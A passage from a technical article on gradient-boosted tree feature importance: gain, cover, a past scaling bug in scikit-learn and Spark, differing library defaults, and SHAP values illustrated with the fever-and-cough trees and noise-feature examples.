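|---|---|---|---|
| Floor area | 12 | 60 | 5 |
| Garage (yes or no) | 2 | 24 | 12 |

Floor area ranks first by total gain and the garage ranks first by average gain, each with 71% of the sum for that measure. Floor area can take any value, so the model uses many splits to fit its curved effect on the price. The later splits make small corrections, and their low gains pull the average down. For example, a 13th split with a gain of 1 would raise floor area's total to 61 and lower its average to 4.7.

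More training can therefore reduce a feature's average gain even as the feature's effect on predictions grows. In the four-row model, the average gain of x₁ falls from 36 after one round to 8 after ten, while its effect on the prediction grows from 3 to 5.9, close to the true 6. Total gain cannot fall, because every new split adds a positive number.

Average gain can help identify features that the model used in only a few splits but that had a strong effect there, which may be worth a closer look. It is the wrong choice for ranking how much each feature contributed to the fit, because it divides total gain by the number of splits and so doesn't reflect how often the model used the feature.

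Published papers do not always make clear which of the two they report. For example, *Data-Driven Stochastic VRP* (2026), which predicts how long repair jobs at a utility will take, describes its gain score as an average improvement across all splits, but its formula divides the sum by the number of trees. The result is Friedman's average, which ranks features exactly as total gain does. For the four-row model after four rounds, it gives 11.8 and 1, whereas XGBoost's "gain" gives 15.75 and 4.

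The distinction also matters when comparing two kinds of model. *Carbon Stars From Gaia DR3* (2025) trains XGBoost and a random forest to find carbon-rich stars in data from the Gaia space telescope. A random forest averages many trees grown independently, each on a random sample of the rows. The paper reports average gain for XGBoost but a total over all splits for the forest. The two charts differ noticeably. One of the top features in XGBoost is a colour (the difference in brightness between two wavelength bands), but no colour scores high in the forest.

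The paper says that the two measures differ but treats both as adequate for ranking. The models may well use the colours differently, but a colour with a few strong splits would also rank higher in XGBoost's chart simply because only that chart divides by the split count. Reporting total gain for XGBoost would have made it possible to tell the two explanations apart.

### What cover measures

In the four-row model, x₁ and x₂ have the same average cover, although x₁ accounts for nine times as much variance. This contradicts *On the global feature importance for interpretable and trustworthy heat demand forecasting* (2026), which shows split count, gain and cover side by side for a model of heating demand and takes high cover to mean that the feature was "consistently found as significant" for all or many predictions. That claim goes further than the common reading of cover as the number of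 rows that a feature affects.

Cover includes every row that reaches a split, even when the split separates only a few of them from the rest. Suppose a tree fitted with squared error has 1,000 loan applicants at its root. A split on past bankruptcy separates 20 of them, whose mean residual differs from that of the others by 10. Its cover is 1,000 and its gain is (20 × 980/1,000) × 10² = 1,960. A split on income into two equal halves whose mean residuals differ by 2.8 also has a cover of 1,000 and a gain of (500 × 500/1,000) × 2.8² = 1,960. A reader therefore cannot tell from cover and gain which of the two features has a large effect on a few people.

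Average cover reflects how high in the trees a feature's splits are. A split at the top receives all the rows, and the splits on the next level share them. In the single tree for the four rows, x₁ has an average cover of 4 and x₂ has 2, only because x₂ is used one level lower.

With logistic loss, cover also depends on how confident the model is, because each row contributes its Hessian, p(1 − p), instead of 1. A hundred rows with a predicted probability of 0.5 have a cover of 25, and the same rows at 0.95 have a cover of 4.75. As predictions become more confident during training, later trees add less and less cover.

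A small classifier makes this visible. Take 100 rows, half of them with target 1 and half with target 0, and a single feature that separates the two groups perfectly. Train stumps with logistic loss, η = 0.5 and λ = 0, starting from a probability of 0.5 for every row. Each round makes exactly the same split on exactly the same rows:

| Round | Probability given to the correct answer before the round | Cover | Stored gain |
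|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 25.0 | 100 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 19.7 | 36.8 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 13.2 | 18.6 |
| 4 | 0.91 | 8.4 | 10.3 |
| 5 | 0.94 | 5.3 | 5.9 |

The average cover is 14.3, although every split divided all 100 rows. If a second feature became useful only in late rounds, it would get a much lower average cover than the first, even if all its splits were at the root. Comparing the cover of two features in a classifier therefore mixes how many rows their splits divided with how early training used them.

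Gain also falls in this example, but it falls because the errors become smaller. A smaller Hessian sum by itself makes gain larger, since it is in the denominator of G²/(H + λ). Take 30 rows whose target is 0 and which the model predicts at 0.95. Their gradients add up to 28.5 and their Hessians to 1.425, so with λ = 1 a leaf containing only these rows scores 28.5²/2.425 = 335. If the model had predicted 0.5, the leaf would score 15²/8.5 = 26. A late split that finds a group of confident mistakes can therefore have a very high gain and a low cover.

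The Hessian sum also limits which splits are possible, because XGBoost's min_child_weight parameter sets a minimum for each side of a split (1 by default). With squared error, this is a minimum number of rows, according to AMD's guide. With logistic loss, four rows are enough to reach a sum of 1 at a predicted probability of 0.5, but 22 are needed at 0.95. A feature that matters only for a small group may therefore be available for splitting in early rounds but not later, once the predicted probabilities for that group are close to 0 or 1. After that, it gets no more gain, cover or splits from that group.

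## A scoring error in scikit-learn and Spark, and how libraries differ today

Friedman's definition adds up the scores of all trees before any scaling. Until 2018, the gradient-boosting models in scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning, instead scaled each tree's scores to sum to 1 and then averaged them over the trees. The result usually looked normal because the averages also summed to 1, but a late tree that corrected tiny errors counted as much as the first tree.

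### What scaling each tree does to the scores

Let Sₘ be the total gain of all splits in tree m, and let Sⱼₘ be the part of it that comes from feature j. For M trees, scikit-learn's old score was

(1/M) Σ Sⱼₘ / Sₘ

The share of total gain is instead

Σ Sⱼₘ / Σ Sₘ

If S is the total gain of the whole model, the second formula equals Σ (Sₘ/S) × (Sⱼₘ/Sₘ). Both scores are therefore weighted averages of the feature's share within each tree. The old score gives every tree the weight 1/M, while the share of total gain gives tree m the weight Sₘ/S, which is that tree's share of the model's gain.

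In the four-row model from the previous section, every tree is a stump, so one feature holds all of the tree's gain:

| Round | Split on | Gain | Weight of the tree in the old score | Weight in total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x₁ | 36 | 25% | 70.2% |
| 2 | x₁ | 9 | 25% | 17.6% |
| 3 | x₂ | 4 | 25% | 7.8% |
| 4 | x₁ | 2.25 | 25% | 4.4% |

The old score gives x₁ 75% and x₂ 25%, while total gain gives them 92% and 8%. With stumps, scaling each tree reduces gain to a count of splits, so the old score also moves towards equal shares for the two features as training continues.

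In deeper trees, gain still determines how each tree's weight is divided among its features, but the weights of the trees are just as wrong. If every tree fit the current residuals completely and the learning rate were 0.1, the squared error would shrink to 81% of its previous value in each round. The 100th tree would then have less than a billionth of the first tree's gain, but the old score would count the two trees equally.

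This can reverse a ranking. Suppose the first ten trees use only feature A, with a total gain of 1,000, and the next 90 use only feature B, with a gain of 1 each. A's share is 92% by total gain but 10% by the old score.

### How users noticed, and the fix

Two users described odd scores on scikit-learn's mailing list before the fix. In *Gradient Boosting*, Chan (2016) trained trees of depth six on Boston house prices. From 712 trees onwards, the importances summed to less than 1, and the sum kept falling as Chan added trees, although the predictions seemed to have converged. Another user suspected rounding errors, but Chan replied that the sum for a forest of randomised trees stayed close to 1.

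A more likely cause is trees without any splits. Once the residuals are almost zero, a new tree may be a single leaf, which has no gain to scale and adds nothing to any feature's importance. The importances then sum to the fraction of trees that have at least one split. If the 712th tree was the first without a split, the sum at that point was 711/712, and with 1,000 trees it would have been as low as 0.71.

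In *impurity criterion in gradient boosted regression trees*, the other user, Lyashevska (2017), compared scikit-learn with gbm, an R package that follows Friedman's equations 44 and 45. The two models were fairly similar, but their importance plots were "rather distinct". Lyashevska asked whether scikit-learn measured the quality of a split differently. Scaling each tree's scores could have caused this difference even if both packages measured split quality the same way.

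Gil Forsyth corrected the calculation in version 0.20.0, released in September 2018. According to scikit-learn's *Release History* (2019), the library now sums the importances before scaling them, and the old method gave too much weight to features that appear in later stages. The error affected only the importances, not the models' predictions. Anyone who used the old scores to select features may have kept the wrong ones.

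### The same error in Spark

Apache Spark, a system for processing large datasets on many computers, had the same error. Spark has scored features in boosted trees since version 2.0.0. The original request, *Feature Importance for GBT*, suggested adapting the code Spark already used for random forests. A later bug report, SPARK-26721, noted that Spark followed scikit-learn's flawed method and needed the same correction.

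The contributor mgaido91 (2019) contributed the fix, and Spark's maintainers merged it in February 2019. Spark had scaled each tree's scores, summed them across trees and scaled the result again, and the fix removed the first scaling. A reviewer asked whether the code comment, which describes an average over all trees scaled to sum to 1, was now out of date. It was still correct because it fits both the old method and the new one, so readers of the documentation could not have found the error from that description.

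One of Spark's automated tests had depended on the wrong result. In its data, one feature is identical to the target. The test trains two models, one that can choose among all features at each split and one that considers only a single randomly picked feature. The old test required the two models to have different top features, so in at least one of them another feature had to score higher than the one identical to the target. After the fix, the identical feature came first in both models, with a score of 1 in the first and about 0.7 in the second.

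Neither mgaido91 nor the reviewers could say exactly why the top features used to differ. The scaling is a plausible reason, because a tree that happened to get only poor features gained little but counted as much as a tree that got the good one.

### Why random forests are less affected

Spark corrected the error for boosted trees only, and scikit-learn's release note names only its two boosting classes. Scaling each tree's scores does little harm in a random forest because all the trees fit the same target, so their total gains are similar. Weighting the trees equally is therefore close to weighting them by total gain.

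Suppose two trees in a forest have total gains of 38 and 42, and a feature accounts for 90% of the gain in the first and 80% in the second. Scaling each tree's gains to sum to 1 and then averaging gives the feature 85%, while summing the raw gains and then scaling gives it 84.75%. In a boosted model the residuals shrink from round to round, so the trees' total gains can differ by many orders of magnitude.

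### What the libraries report by default

The libraries still compute feature importance differently, even though the error has been fixed. The next table lists each library's default score, and the last column gives the value of each formula for the same four stumps.

| Library and function | Default score | Scaling | x₁ and x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost in R, xgb.importance | Total gain, with cover and split count in further columns | Sums to 1 | 0.92, 0.08 |
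| XGBoost in Python, feature_importances_ | Average gain | Sums to 1 | 0.80, 0.20 |
| XGBoost in Python, get_score | Split count | None | 3, 1 |
| XGBoost in Python, plot_importance | Split count | None | 3, 1 |
| LightGBM in Python, feature_importances_ | Split count | None | 3, 1 |
| LightGBM in R, lgb.importance | Total gain, with cover and split count in further columns | Sums to 1 | 0.92, 0.08 |
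| CatBoost, models other than ranking models | Change in predictions | Sums to 100 | 92.2, 7.8 |
| scikit-learn from 0.20.0, feature_importances_ | Total fall in squared error | Sums to 1 | 0.92, 0.08 |
| H2O, gradient boosting | Total fall in squared error | Top feature gets 1 | 1, 0.08 |

In R, XGBoost divides each importance score by that score's sum over all features and sorts the table by gain (*R/xgb.importance.R*). In Python, get_score and plot_importance use split count by default, according to the current XGBoost reference. The reference lists five possible scores for feature_importances_, which belongs to the interface modelled on scikit-learn, but doesn't name a default. In the source code of an older release, the default is average gain. The release notes for XGBoost *3.3.0* (June 2026) list no change to importance scores.

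That default was once different. A post on the Chinese programming site CSDN, *xgboost的特征重要性feature_importance计算*, quotes earlier code in which feature_importances_ was the split count, scaled to sum to 1. Upgrading the library could therefore change a ranking even if the trees stayed the same.

The word "gain" also means different things in different libraries. In XGBoost's Python interface it means the average gain, while in LightGBM, Microsoft's boosting library, it means the total. However, *LightGBM*, a manual page for the separate model-explanation tool ELI5, describes LightGBM's gain as an average. ELI5 also uses gain by default for these models, whereas LightGBM defaults to split count.

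CatBoost, a boosting library from the company Yandex, does not use the gains at all. For models other than ranking models, CatBoost's *Feature importance* calculates the score from the values in the finished leaves. It compares pairs of leaves that lie on opposite sides of a split on the feature. If the leaves have values v₁ and v₂ and contain c₁ and c₂ rows, the pair adds

(v₁ − v̄)² c₁ + (v₂ − v̄)² c₂

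where v̄ is the average of the two values, weighted by the numbers of rows. In round 1 of the four-row model the leaf values are −1.5 and 1.5, with two rows each, so x₁ gets 2.25 × 2 + 2.25 × 2 = 9. This is the gain of 36 multiplied by the square of the learning rate, 0.5. The factor is the same in every round, so CatBoost's shares equal those of total gain here. In deeper trees the two can differ, because CatBoost compares final leaf values while gain describes the improvement at the moment of the split.

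CatBoost can also combine several features into one. It then divides the combined feature's score equally among the original features.

For ranking models, such as those that order search results, CatBoost's default score estimates how much the loss would increase without a feature. It does this by removing the feature from the existing trees instead of training a new model. A feature that is the same for every result of a search can move all their predictions up or down without changing their order. CatBoost's default score for other models could rank such a feature highly, but the score for ranking models would not. The score for ranking models needs a dataset, and it can be negative, which would mean that the loss is lower without the feature.

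H2O, another machine-learning platform, adds up reductions in squared error, as Friedman did. According to its documentation, *Variable Importance*, the displayed scores lie between 0 and 1 but do not sum to 1. A score of 0.5 means half the importance of the top feature, whereas in scikit-learn it means half of the total importance. For XGBoost models trained within H2O, it uses XGBoost's gains.

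### One model, two rankings

Two analysts can load the same XGBoost model and report different top features without either making a mistake. In the earlier house-price example, R would rank floor area first, by total gain, while `feature_importances_` in Python would rank the garage first, by average gain. The analysts could not tell from the two charts that the scores are different.

They could even disagree within Python. If the colleague drew a chart with plot_importance, floor area would be first again, because it has more splits. Google warns in a short course that sums of split scores and split counts are not directly comparable. Converting both to percentages does not help, because a percentage of splits still measures something different from a percentage of gain.

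In XGBoost, get_score leaves out unused features, while feature_importances_ returns zeros for them. Anyone who averages get_score results over several models has to count the missing scores as zeros, or a feature that only one model used will look more important than it was.

### Models with several classes

With more than two classes, XGBoost's importance functions pool the trees of all classes. Total gain is summed over the classes, although the Python reference describes the result as "averaged".

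Pooling gain across classes weights each class by its total gain, so a class with little gain hardly affects the ranking. Suppose a model distinguishes healthy patients, patients with flu and patients with a rare tropical disease, and the trees for these classes have total gains of 600, 380 and 20. Recent travel accounts for 2% of the gain in each of the first two classes and 90% in the third. Its pooled gain is 0.02 × 980 + 0.9 × 20 = 37.6, or 3.8% of the total of 1,000. A doctor who saw only the pooled scores might conclude that asking about travel is unnecessary.

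In R, users can calculate importance for each class separately by passing the numbers of the trees to include. XGBoost's *Feature importance* demonstrates this with a model of three iris species and five rounds. Each round grows one tree per species in the same order, so trees 1, 4, 7, 10 and 13 belong to the first species. In Python, the function trees_to_dataframe lists every split with its tree and gain, so users can add up the gains for each class. Separating the classes is impossible with XGBoost's newer option of growing one tree for all classes together, because each split then serves all of them.

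### What to report with an importance score

A published ranking should include the library and its version, the type of score, the scaling and, for a model with several classes, whether scores are pooled across classes. A caption could give all of this as "XGBoost 3.3.0, total gain, scaled to sum to 1, all classes pooled". The word "gain" alone is not enough, and neither is the function's name, since its default may have changed.

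For XGBoost and LightGBM, publishing each feature's split count and unscaled total gain is even better, because readers can then calculate the average gain and all the shares, and check whether the ranking depends on which score the author chose.

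## The fever and cough trees: how a feature's gain can fall when its effect grows

Total gain depends on the order in which a tree uses the features, a weakness that remains even when a report states the library, the version and the type of score. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) demonstrated this in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* with two small trees that predict a patient's risk of a disease from two symptoms, fever and cough. Cough has a larger effect but a lower gain in the second tree than in the first.

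### The two trees and their gains

Model A predicts a risk of 80 for patients who have both symptoms and 0 for everyone else. Model B is the same, except that it adds 10 whenever the patient has a cough.

| Fever | Cough | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0 | 0 |
| Yes | No | 0 | 0 |
| No | Yes | 0 | 10 |
| Yes | Yes | 80 | 90 |

The paper assumes that the same number of rows reaches each leaf and that the tree predicts every row exactly, so one row per leaf is enough for the sums. Gain is again the fall in squared residuals, without the factor ½.

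Model A has a mean of 20 and splits on fever first. The mean is 0 without fever and 40 with it, so each side's mean is 20 away from the overall mean and the gain is 4 × 20² = 1,600. The split on cough then divides the patients with fever into risks of 0 and 80, each 40 away from their mean, so the gain is 2 × 40² = 3,200. Splitting the patients without fever gains nothing, since they all have a risk of 0.

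Model B has a mean of 25. Splitting on fever first would again gain 1,600, because the means would be 5 and 45. Splitting on cough gives means of 0 and 50 and a gain of 4 × 25² = 2,500, so greedy training starts with cough. Among the patients with a cough, the split on fever separates 10 from 90 and gains 2 × 40² = 3,200.

| | Gain of fever | Gain of cough | Cough's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1,600 | 3,200 | 67% |
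| Model B | 3,200 | 2,500 | 44% |

Having a cough raises the predicted risk by 10 more in model B than in model A, with or without fever, yet the gain for cough is 700 lower in model B. Fever has the same effect in both models (80 with a cough, 0 without), but its gain is twice as high in model B.

The features have swapped places in the tree. Most of the risk comes from having both symptoms together, which only the second split can capture, so its gain is 3,200 in both models, whichever symptom it uses. The second split had the same kind of advantage in Scornet's product of two features. In model A the two symptoms play identical roles, so a tie-break decides which one comes first, and the other order would swap their gains.

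Cough's split count also falls as its effect grows. Both trees in the paper's drawing have four leaves, so cough has two splits in model A and one in model B. The seemingly useless splits were not pruned because of tiny differences that the figure rounds away. An earlier version of the paper, *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles* (2017), defines gain as the reduction in mean squared error, which divides the gains above by four but does not change the reversal.

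### What consistency requires

Lundberg and colleagues call an importance method consistent if changing a model so that a feature has a larger impact never lowers that feature's score. Without this property, scores are also unreliable for comparing two features in the same model. In model B, depending on the other symptom, cough changes the risk by 10 or 90 and fever changes it by 0 or 80, but total gain ranks fever first.

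Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) give the formal version in *Explainable AI for Trees*. Let v(S) be the model's expected output for one patient when we know only the features in the set S. If, for every S, adding feature i to S raises v by at least as much in the new model as in the old one, then the score of i must not be lower in the new model.

One could object that this definition concerns the model's output, whereas gain measures a fall in error. The objection does not rescue gain, because the same test works with errors. Let v(S) be the fall in squared error that the features in S make possible:

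| Fall in squared error due to cough | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| When cough comes first | 1,600 | 2,500 |
| When cough comes after fever | 3,200 | 4,100 |

Splitting on cough removes 900 more squared error in model B than in model A, whichever position the split is in. Cough's total gain falls only because cough is the lower split in model A's tree and the upper split in model B's.

### SHAP values

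SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanation) values do not depend on any single order. They apply the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. The method starts from the model's average prediction, reveals one row's features one at a time, and assigns each feature the resulting change in the expected prediction. A feature's SHAP value is the average of these changes over all possible orders.

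For a patient with both symptoms there are two orders:

| Model and order | Expected risk, step by step | Credit to fever | Credit to cough |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, fever first | 20, 40, 80 | 20 | 40 |
| A, cough first | 20, 40, 80 | 40 | 20 |
| B, fever first | 25, 45, 90 | 20 | 45 |
| B, cough first | 25, 50, 90 | 40 | 25 |

In model A, fever and cough each have a SHAP value of 30. In model B, fever still has 30 and cough has 35. In each model, the two values add up to the difference between the model's average prediction and its prediction for this patient, which is 60 in model A and 65 in model B.

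With M features, the formula for feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ], summed over all sets S that do not contain i

The first bracket is the fraction of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. With two features, S is either empty or contains only the other feature, and each case has a weight of ½.

A uniqueness theorem supports this formula. Among methods that write a prediction as a constant plus one number per feature, only SHAP values meet three conditions at once: the numbers add up to the prediction, the method is consistent, and a feature that never changes v gets zero.

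An older method for explaining single predictions, by Ando Saabas, is also inconsistent. It follows the patient's path through the tree and credits each split with the change in the expected output, so it considers only the order in which the tree makes its splits. For the patient with both symptoms, it gives cough 40 in model A and 25 in model B. Gain credits each split with the reduction in training error in the same way, and is inconsistent for the same reason.

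Lundberg and colleagues also tested whether people find SHAP values natural. They showed model A's tree to 34 participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk and asked them to divide the rise in risk from 20 to 80 between the symptoms. Most often, participants split it equally, as SHAP does. Fewer gave more to fever, the first split, and fewer still gave more to cough, as the Saabas method does. This supports SHAP as a fair way to describe a tree's output, but the participants did not judge which symptom helps predict the disease.

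### TreeSHAP

Using the formula directly takes a lot of computation, because each additional feature doubles the number of sets S. A model with 100 features has about 10³⁰ of them. The TreeSHAP algorithm instead uses the structure of the trees to compute the exact values.

Tree SHAP first computes v(S) for a tree. From the top, it follows the row's own branch wherever the split uses a feature in S. At any other split, it follows both branches and averages their results, weighting each by the share of training rows that went that way. The cover stored at each split supplies these weights, so the calculation doesn't need the training data.

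The second step handles the sets together rather than one by one. As the algorithm moves down the tree, it tracks what proportion of the sets of each size would reach each leaf. For T trees with up to L leaves and depth D, the work grows in proportion to TLD² rather than exponentially with the number of features. Lundberg and colleagues report that explaining one prediction of an XGBoost model with 1,000 trees of depth ten and 100 features takes 0.08 seconds.

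### How the two scores add up over trees

A boosted model's prediction is the sum of its trees' outputs, and the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. A feature's SHAP value for the whole model is therefore exactly the sum of its SHAP values for the individual trees. Because these values can be positive or negative, a later tree can cancel what an earlier one contributed.

The model of the four customers' bills from the first section shows the cancellation. For a stump, a row's SHAP value is its leaf value minus the average leaf value. In round 1, "any" adds ⅓ to the prediction for every customer who bought something. Round 4 subtracts 1/9, leaving a SHAP value of 2/9. After many rounds the value approaches zero, consistent with a finished model that depends only on A and B.

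Gains never cancel, so the gains of 1.333 and 0.148 for "any" in those two rounds add up, even though they measure different things. The first is the improvement over a constant prediction, and the second is the improvement on the error left by three earlier trees, including the mistakes those trees made.

The reductions in loss from the shrunken steps do add up to the total reduction, as they did in the four-row model. Jiang, Zhang and Zhang (2026) point out in *qshap* that the residuals already reflect the effect of the earlier trees, so the loss can be divided up without considering every pair of trees.

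### When the order of splits stops mattering

The order of splits within a tree cannot matter if every tree is a stump. Boosted stumps with a small learning rate would fit the two symptoms as separate effects, 40 each in model A, and 40 for fever and 50 for cough in model B. After long training and a correction for the learning rate, fever's total gain would be 1,600 in both models, while cough's would rise from 1,600 in model A to 2,500 in model B. But the predictions would be less accurate, because stumps cannot represent a risk that arises only when both symptoms are present. For a patient with both, they would predict 60 instead of 80 in model A and 70 instead of 90 in model B. The order of the rounds can still affect the gains when features overlap, as "any" does with the two services.

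With deeper trees, boosting does not remove the problem by itself. Suppose we boost trees of depth two on the four patients, with a learning rate of 0.3, no penalties and the mean as the starting constant. The first tree fits the residuals exactly, and after shrinkage 70% of every residual remains. The second tree therefore faces the same pattern on a smaller scale and makes the same splits in the same order (provided that the software always breaks model A's tie in favour of fever). Each gain is 49% of the one before, so the totals approach the first tree's gains divided by 0.51:

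| Total gain after many rounds | Fever | Cough |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 3,137 | 6,275 |
| Model B | 6,275 | 4,902 |

Cough loses and fever gains in the same proportions as in the single trees, however many rounds the training runs.

Averaging over trees helps only if the trees use the features in different orders. In the extreme case, each tree picks the feature for every split completely at random and keeps growing until it has used every feature. Sutera, Louppe and colleagues (2021) proved in *From global to local MDI variable importances for random forests* that, with infinitely many rows and such trees, a feature's average gain is exactly a Shapley value. The payoff to be divided is the mutual information between the features and the target, which measures how much knowing the features reduces uncertainty about the target. The proof assumes that all features are categorical, that each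 split makes one branch per category, and that gain is measured by the reduction in entropy instead of squared error.

In the fever and cough example, half of the random trees would start with fever and half with cough. With squared error again, cough's average gain would be (3,200 + 1,600)/2 = 2,400 in model A and (2,500 + 4,100)/2 = 3,300 in model B, while fever's would be 2,400 in both. Cough's score now rises with its effect.

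The proof no longer holds when the tree compares features to choose a split. Sutera and colleagues show that if each split uses the best of two or more randomly picked features, the gains still add up to the full mutual information and an irrelevant feature still gets zero, but two equally informative features may get different scores, and consistency can fail. By default, XGBoost compares all the features at every split, the opposite extreme from picking one at random, and it fits residuals instead of the original target.

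For boosted trees with more than one split, the known guarantees cover only targets without interactions. Sun studies a score much like the Saabas method, which also uses only the tree's own order. If the features are independent and the target is a sum of functions of one feature each, then with unlimited data each feature's score converges to its true part of the sum as the number of trees grows. This result doesn't cover the fever and cough example because the two features interact.

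Jiang, Zhang and Zhang (2024), in *Fast Calculation of Feature Contributions in Boosting Trees*, introduced Q-SHAP, an algorithm that also averages over orders but doesn't need random trees. It divides R², the fraction of the target's variance that a model explains, among the features. This is harder than dividing a prediction because R² uses squared error, and squaring a tree's output creates a product for every pair of leaves. For the two symptoms, Q-SHAP would give cough the same scores as the random trees, 2,400 in model A (50% of R²) and 3,300 in model B (58%).

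In a boosted model, the algorithm does this for one tree at a time and adds up the results. This corrects for the order of splits within each tree, but the scores still depend on the history of the boosting rounds. For stumps, its shares are the same as those of total gain, since each tree has only one feature to credit. In the bills example, "any" would again have an 80% share in the limit.

How much the order matters depends on the interactions in the data. Lundberg and colleagues simulated datasets with 200 independent features and strong three-way interactions, then compared methods for finding the features that the true model used. Rankings based on SHAP values recovered more of these features than rankings based on total gain, on average over 1,000 datasets, both for a single tree and for ten trees. These simulations were a hard case for gain, and boosted models usually have many more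 than ten trees.

### Model output and predictive value

SHAP values describe what the model does with a feature, whether or not the model is right. If the disease turned out to strike at random, the patient with both symptoms would still get 30 for fever and 30 for cough in model A. Jiang and colleagues similarly point out that averaging SHAP values over many rows to get a global score does not divide up the model's accuracy. Gain does use the target, but only on the training rows.

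The usual evidence for SHAP has the same limit. In one experiment, Lundberg and colleagues trained an XGBoost model to rate the sentiment of 11,712 tweets about airlines. For each of 2,928 other tweets, they used each method to pick the word with the most negative influence, then replaced that word's value with its value from a random tweet. The model's rating rose most when they used SHAP. This confirms that SHAP finds what moves the model's output, which is what it is designed to do. Gain was at a disadvantage in this test because it gives one ranking for all tweets, so the word it picked out was "thank" every time.

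One remedy is to apply the Shapley formula to the loss instead of the prediction. Lundberg and colleagues tried this on a model that predicts how long hospital procedures take. They trained it on one year of data, applied it to the next three years and deliberately swapped the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13 partway through. The swap wasn't noticeable in the model's overall error, but the part of the error due to the room 6 feature changed visibly when the swap began. This method requires the true durations, whereas ordinary SHAP values can be computed without them.

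Sun instead multiplies each tree's SHAP values by the residuals of rows not used for training, then adds up the products. A feature can then score near or below zero if its contributions don't move predictions in the direction of those residuals.

### Features that the model does not know

The Shapley formula needs the expected output when some features are unknown, and there is more than one way to define it. In this example, model A's tree makes predictions for ten patients. Four have both symptoms, four have neither, one has only a fever and one has only a cough. The average prediction is 32. Half the patients have a fever and half have a cough, and the two symptoms are interchangeable.

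The expected risk for a patient known to have a cough can be calculated in two ways. Averaging over the five patients with a cough, four of whom also have a fever, gives 64. Keeping the cough and drawing the fever value from all ten patients gives 40. Both methods treat the symptoms alike, so each symptom gets 24 for a patient who has both.

TreeSHAP combines the two as it moves through the tree. The tree splits on fever first, so if only the fever is known, the algorithm weights the cough branches by the patients with fever and gets 64. If only the cough is known, it weights the fever branches by all ten patients and gets 40. The SHAP values are 36 for fever and 12 for cough. The order of the splits still affects these values through the weights, even though the formula averages over both orders of the features. This did not happen in the earlier example because the symptoms were independent.

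Lundberg and colleagues use the walk through the tree by default and offer drawing unknown features independently as an option. But independent draws can produce patients who could not exist, and Sun notes that averaging over similar rows lets credit spread between correlated features. A feature the model never uses can then get a nonzero value because it is correlated with one the model does use.

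### From SHAP values to a ranking

To rank the features of a whole model, one has to combine the SHAP values of many rows. In the fever and cough models they average zero over the four patients, so a plain average would be useless. The usual solution is to average their absolute values:

| Patient | Fever in A | Cough in A | Fever in B | Cough in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both symptoms | 30 | 30 | 30 | 35 |
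| Fever only | 10 | −30 | 10 | −35 |
| Cough only | −30 | 10 | −30 | 15 |
| Neither | −10 | −10 | −10 | −15 |
| Mean absolute value | 20 | 20 | 20 | 25 |

The ranking is right in both models. The symptoms tie in A, and cough comes first in B, where only its score has changed.

No theorem justifies this last step, and Sun calls the resulting score only a heuristic. Consistency applies to the signed values, so a change to the model that raises a feature's SHAP value for some patient from −30 to −20 is consistent, even though it lowers the mean absolute value. Sun adds that the score, like gain, depends strongly on how many distinct values a feature has.

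Averaging absolute SHAP values also affects how much weight rare effects get. Suppose a model adds 20 for a feature that half the rows have and 100 for an independent feature that 5% of the rows have. The common feature has SHAP values of 10 and −10, with a mean absolute value of 10. The rare feature has a SHAP value of 95 for the rows that have it and −5 for the rest, with a mean absolute value of 9.5, so the common feature ranks first. Averaging the squares instead gives 100 for the common feature and 475 for the rare one. These averages are the variances that the features contribute. Total gain would reflect them after long training with stumps, and would rank the rare feature first by almost five to one.

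Lundberg and colleagues recommend plotting the SHAP values of all rows, so that a reader can tell a small effect on everyone from a large effect on a few. Their plot for a model of death risk has long tails for many medical tests, because the results greatly change the predicted risk for a few people but have little effect for most.

### Ranking the features of one prediction

SHAP values may not be the best way to rank features, even for a single prediction. *TreeGrad-Ranker* (Li, Yu and Low, 2026) judges a ranking by two common tests. The insertion test reveals the features from the top of the ranking down and averages the expected prediction over the steps, and a high average is good. The deletion test does the same from the bottom up, and a low average is good. Doing well on both is closely related to finding a set of features that makes the prediction as high as possible when only those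 features are known and as low as possible when only the others are.

The paper proves that every linear method, including SHAP, can fail at this task. A method is linear if its scores for a sum of models equal the sums of its scores for each model. With more than three features, there are always two sets for which using the scores to pick the better one is no more reliable than a coin toss. With N features, a model has 2ᴺ expected outputs, one for each set of known features, and a linear method reduces them to N scores. The proof shows only that such pairs of sets exist, so SHAP rankings may still be far better than chance on typical predictions.

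TreeGrad-Ranker searches directly for a good set of features. It treats each feature as partly known, calculates how the objective would change if the feature were slightly better known, adjusts the features to improve the objective, and repeats. A feature's score is the average of its calculated rates of change over all the steps. On nine public datasets, the method did significantly better than SHAP and its relatives on the insertion test and remained competitive on the deletion test. Some advantage was to be expected because the method optimises a goal closely related to the tests. The main results are for single trees, and the boosted models in the appendix have only five trees each.

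Li and colleagues also found that Linear TreeShap, a faster successor to TreeSHAP, can accumulate large rounding errors in deep trees. The errors were up to 10¹⁵ times as large as those of TreeGrad-Shap, their own algorithm for computing SHAP values. Boosted models usually have shallower trees, where the problem is smaller.

TreeGrad-Ranker avoids the coin-toss result by giving up linearity, the property that lets SHAP values add up over trees. Adding its scores for the separate trees generally doesn't give its scores for the boosted model, so it has to score the whole ensemble at once.

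## Noise features: why useless columns collect importance over many rounds

SHAP values reduce the effect of split order but, like gain, reflect patterns that a model has learned from chance. Zhang and colleagues showed how much such patterns can distort gain. They used the target 0.1·x₁ + ε, where x₁ is a yes-or-no feature and ε is normal noise with variance 1, and added two noise features unrelated to the target: x₂, which has six equally likely categories, and x₃, a normally distributed number. Over 1,000 repetitions, both noise features typically had a higher gain than x₁.

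x₁ has a real but weak effect, explaining only 0.25% of the target's variance if it is "yes" in half the rows. But a reader of the importance chart would discard this one useful column and keep two columns of random values.

### Why a split on a noise feature has a gain

With squared error and no penalties, even a split on a noise feature almost always has a positive gain, and its average is easy to work out. Suppose the residuals are pure noise with mean 0 and variance σ². The mean r̄ of n such residuals has an average square of σ²/n, so n r̄² averages σ² however many rows there are. This applies to the left side, the right side and the undivided group, so the gain averages σ² + σ² − σ² = σ². (Gain here is again the fall in squared residuals, without the factor ½.)

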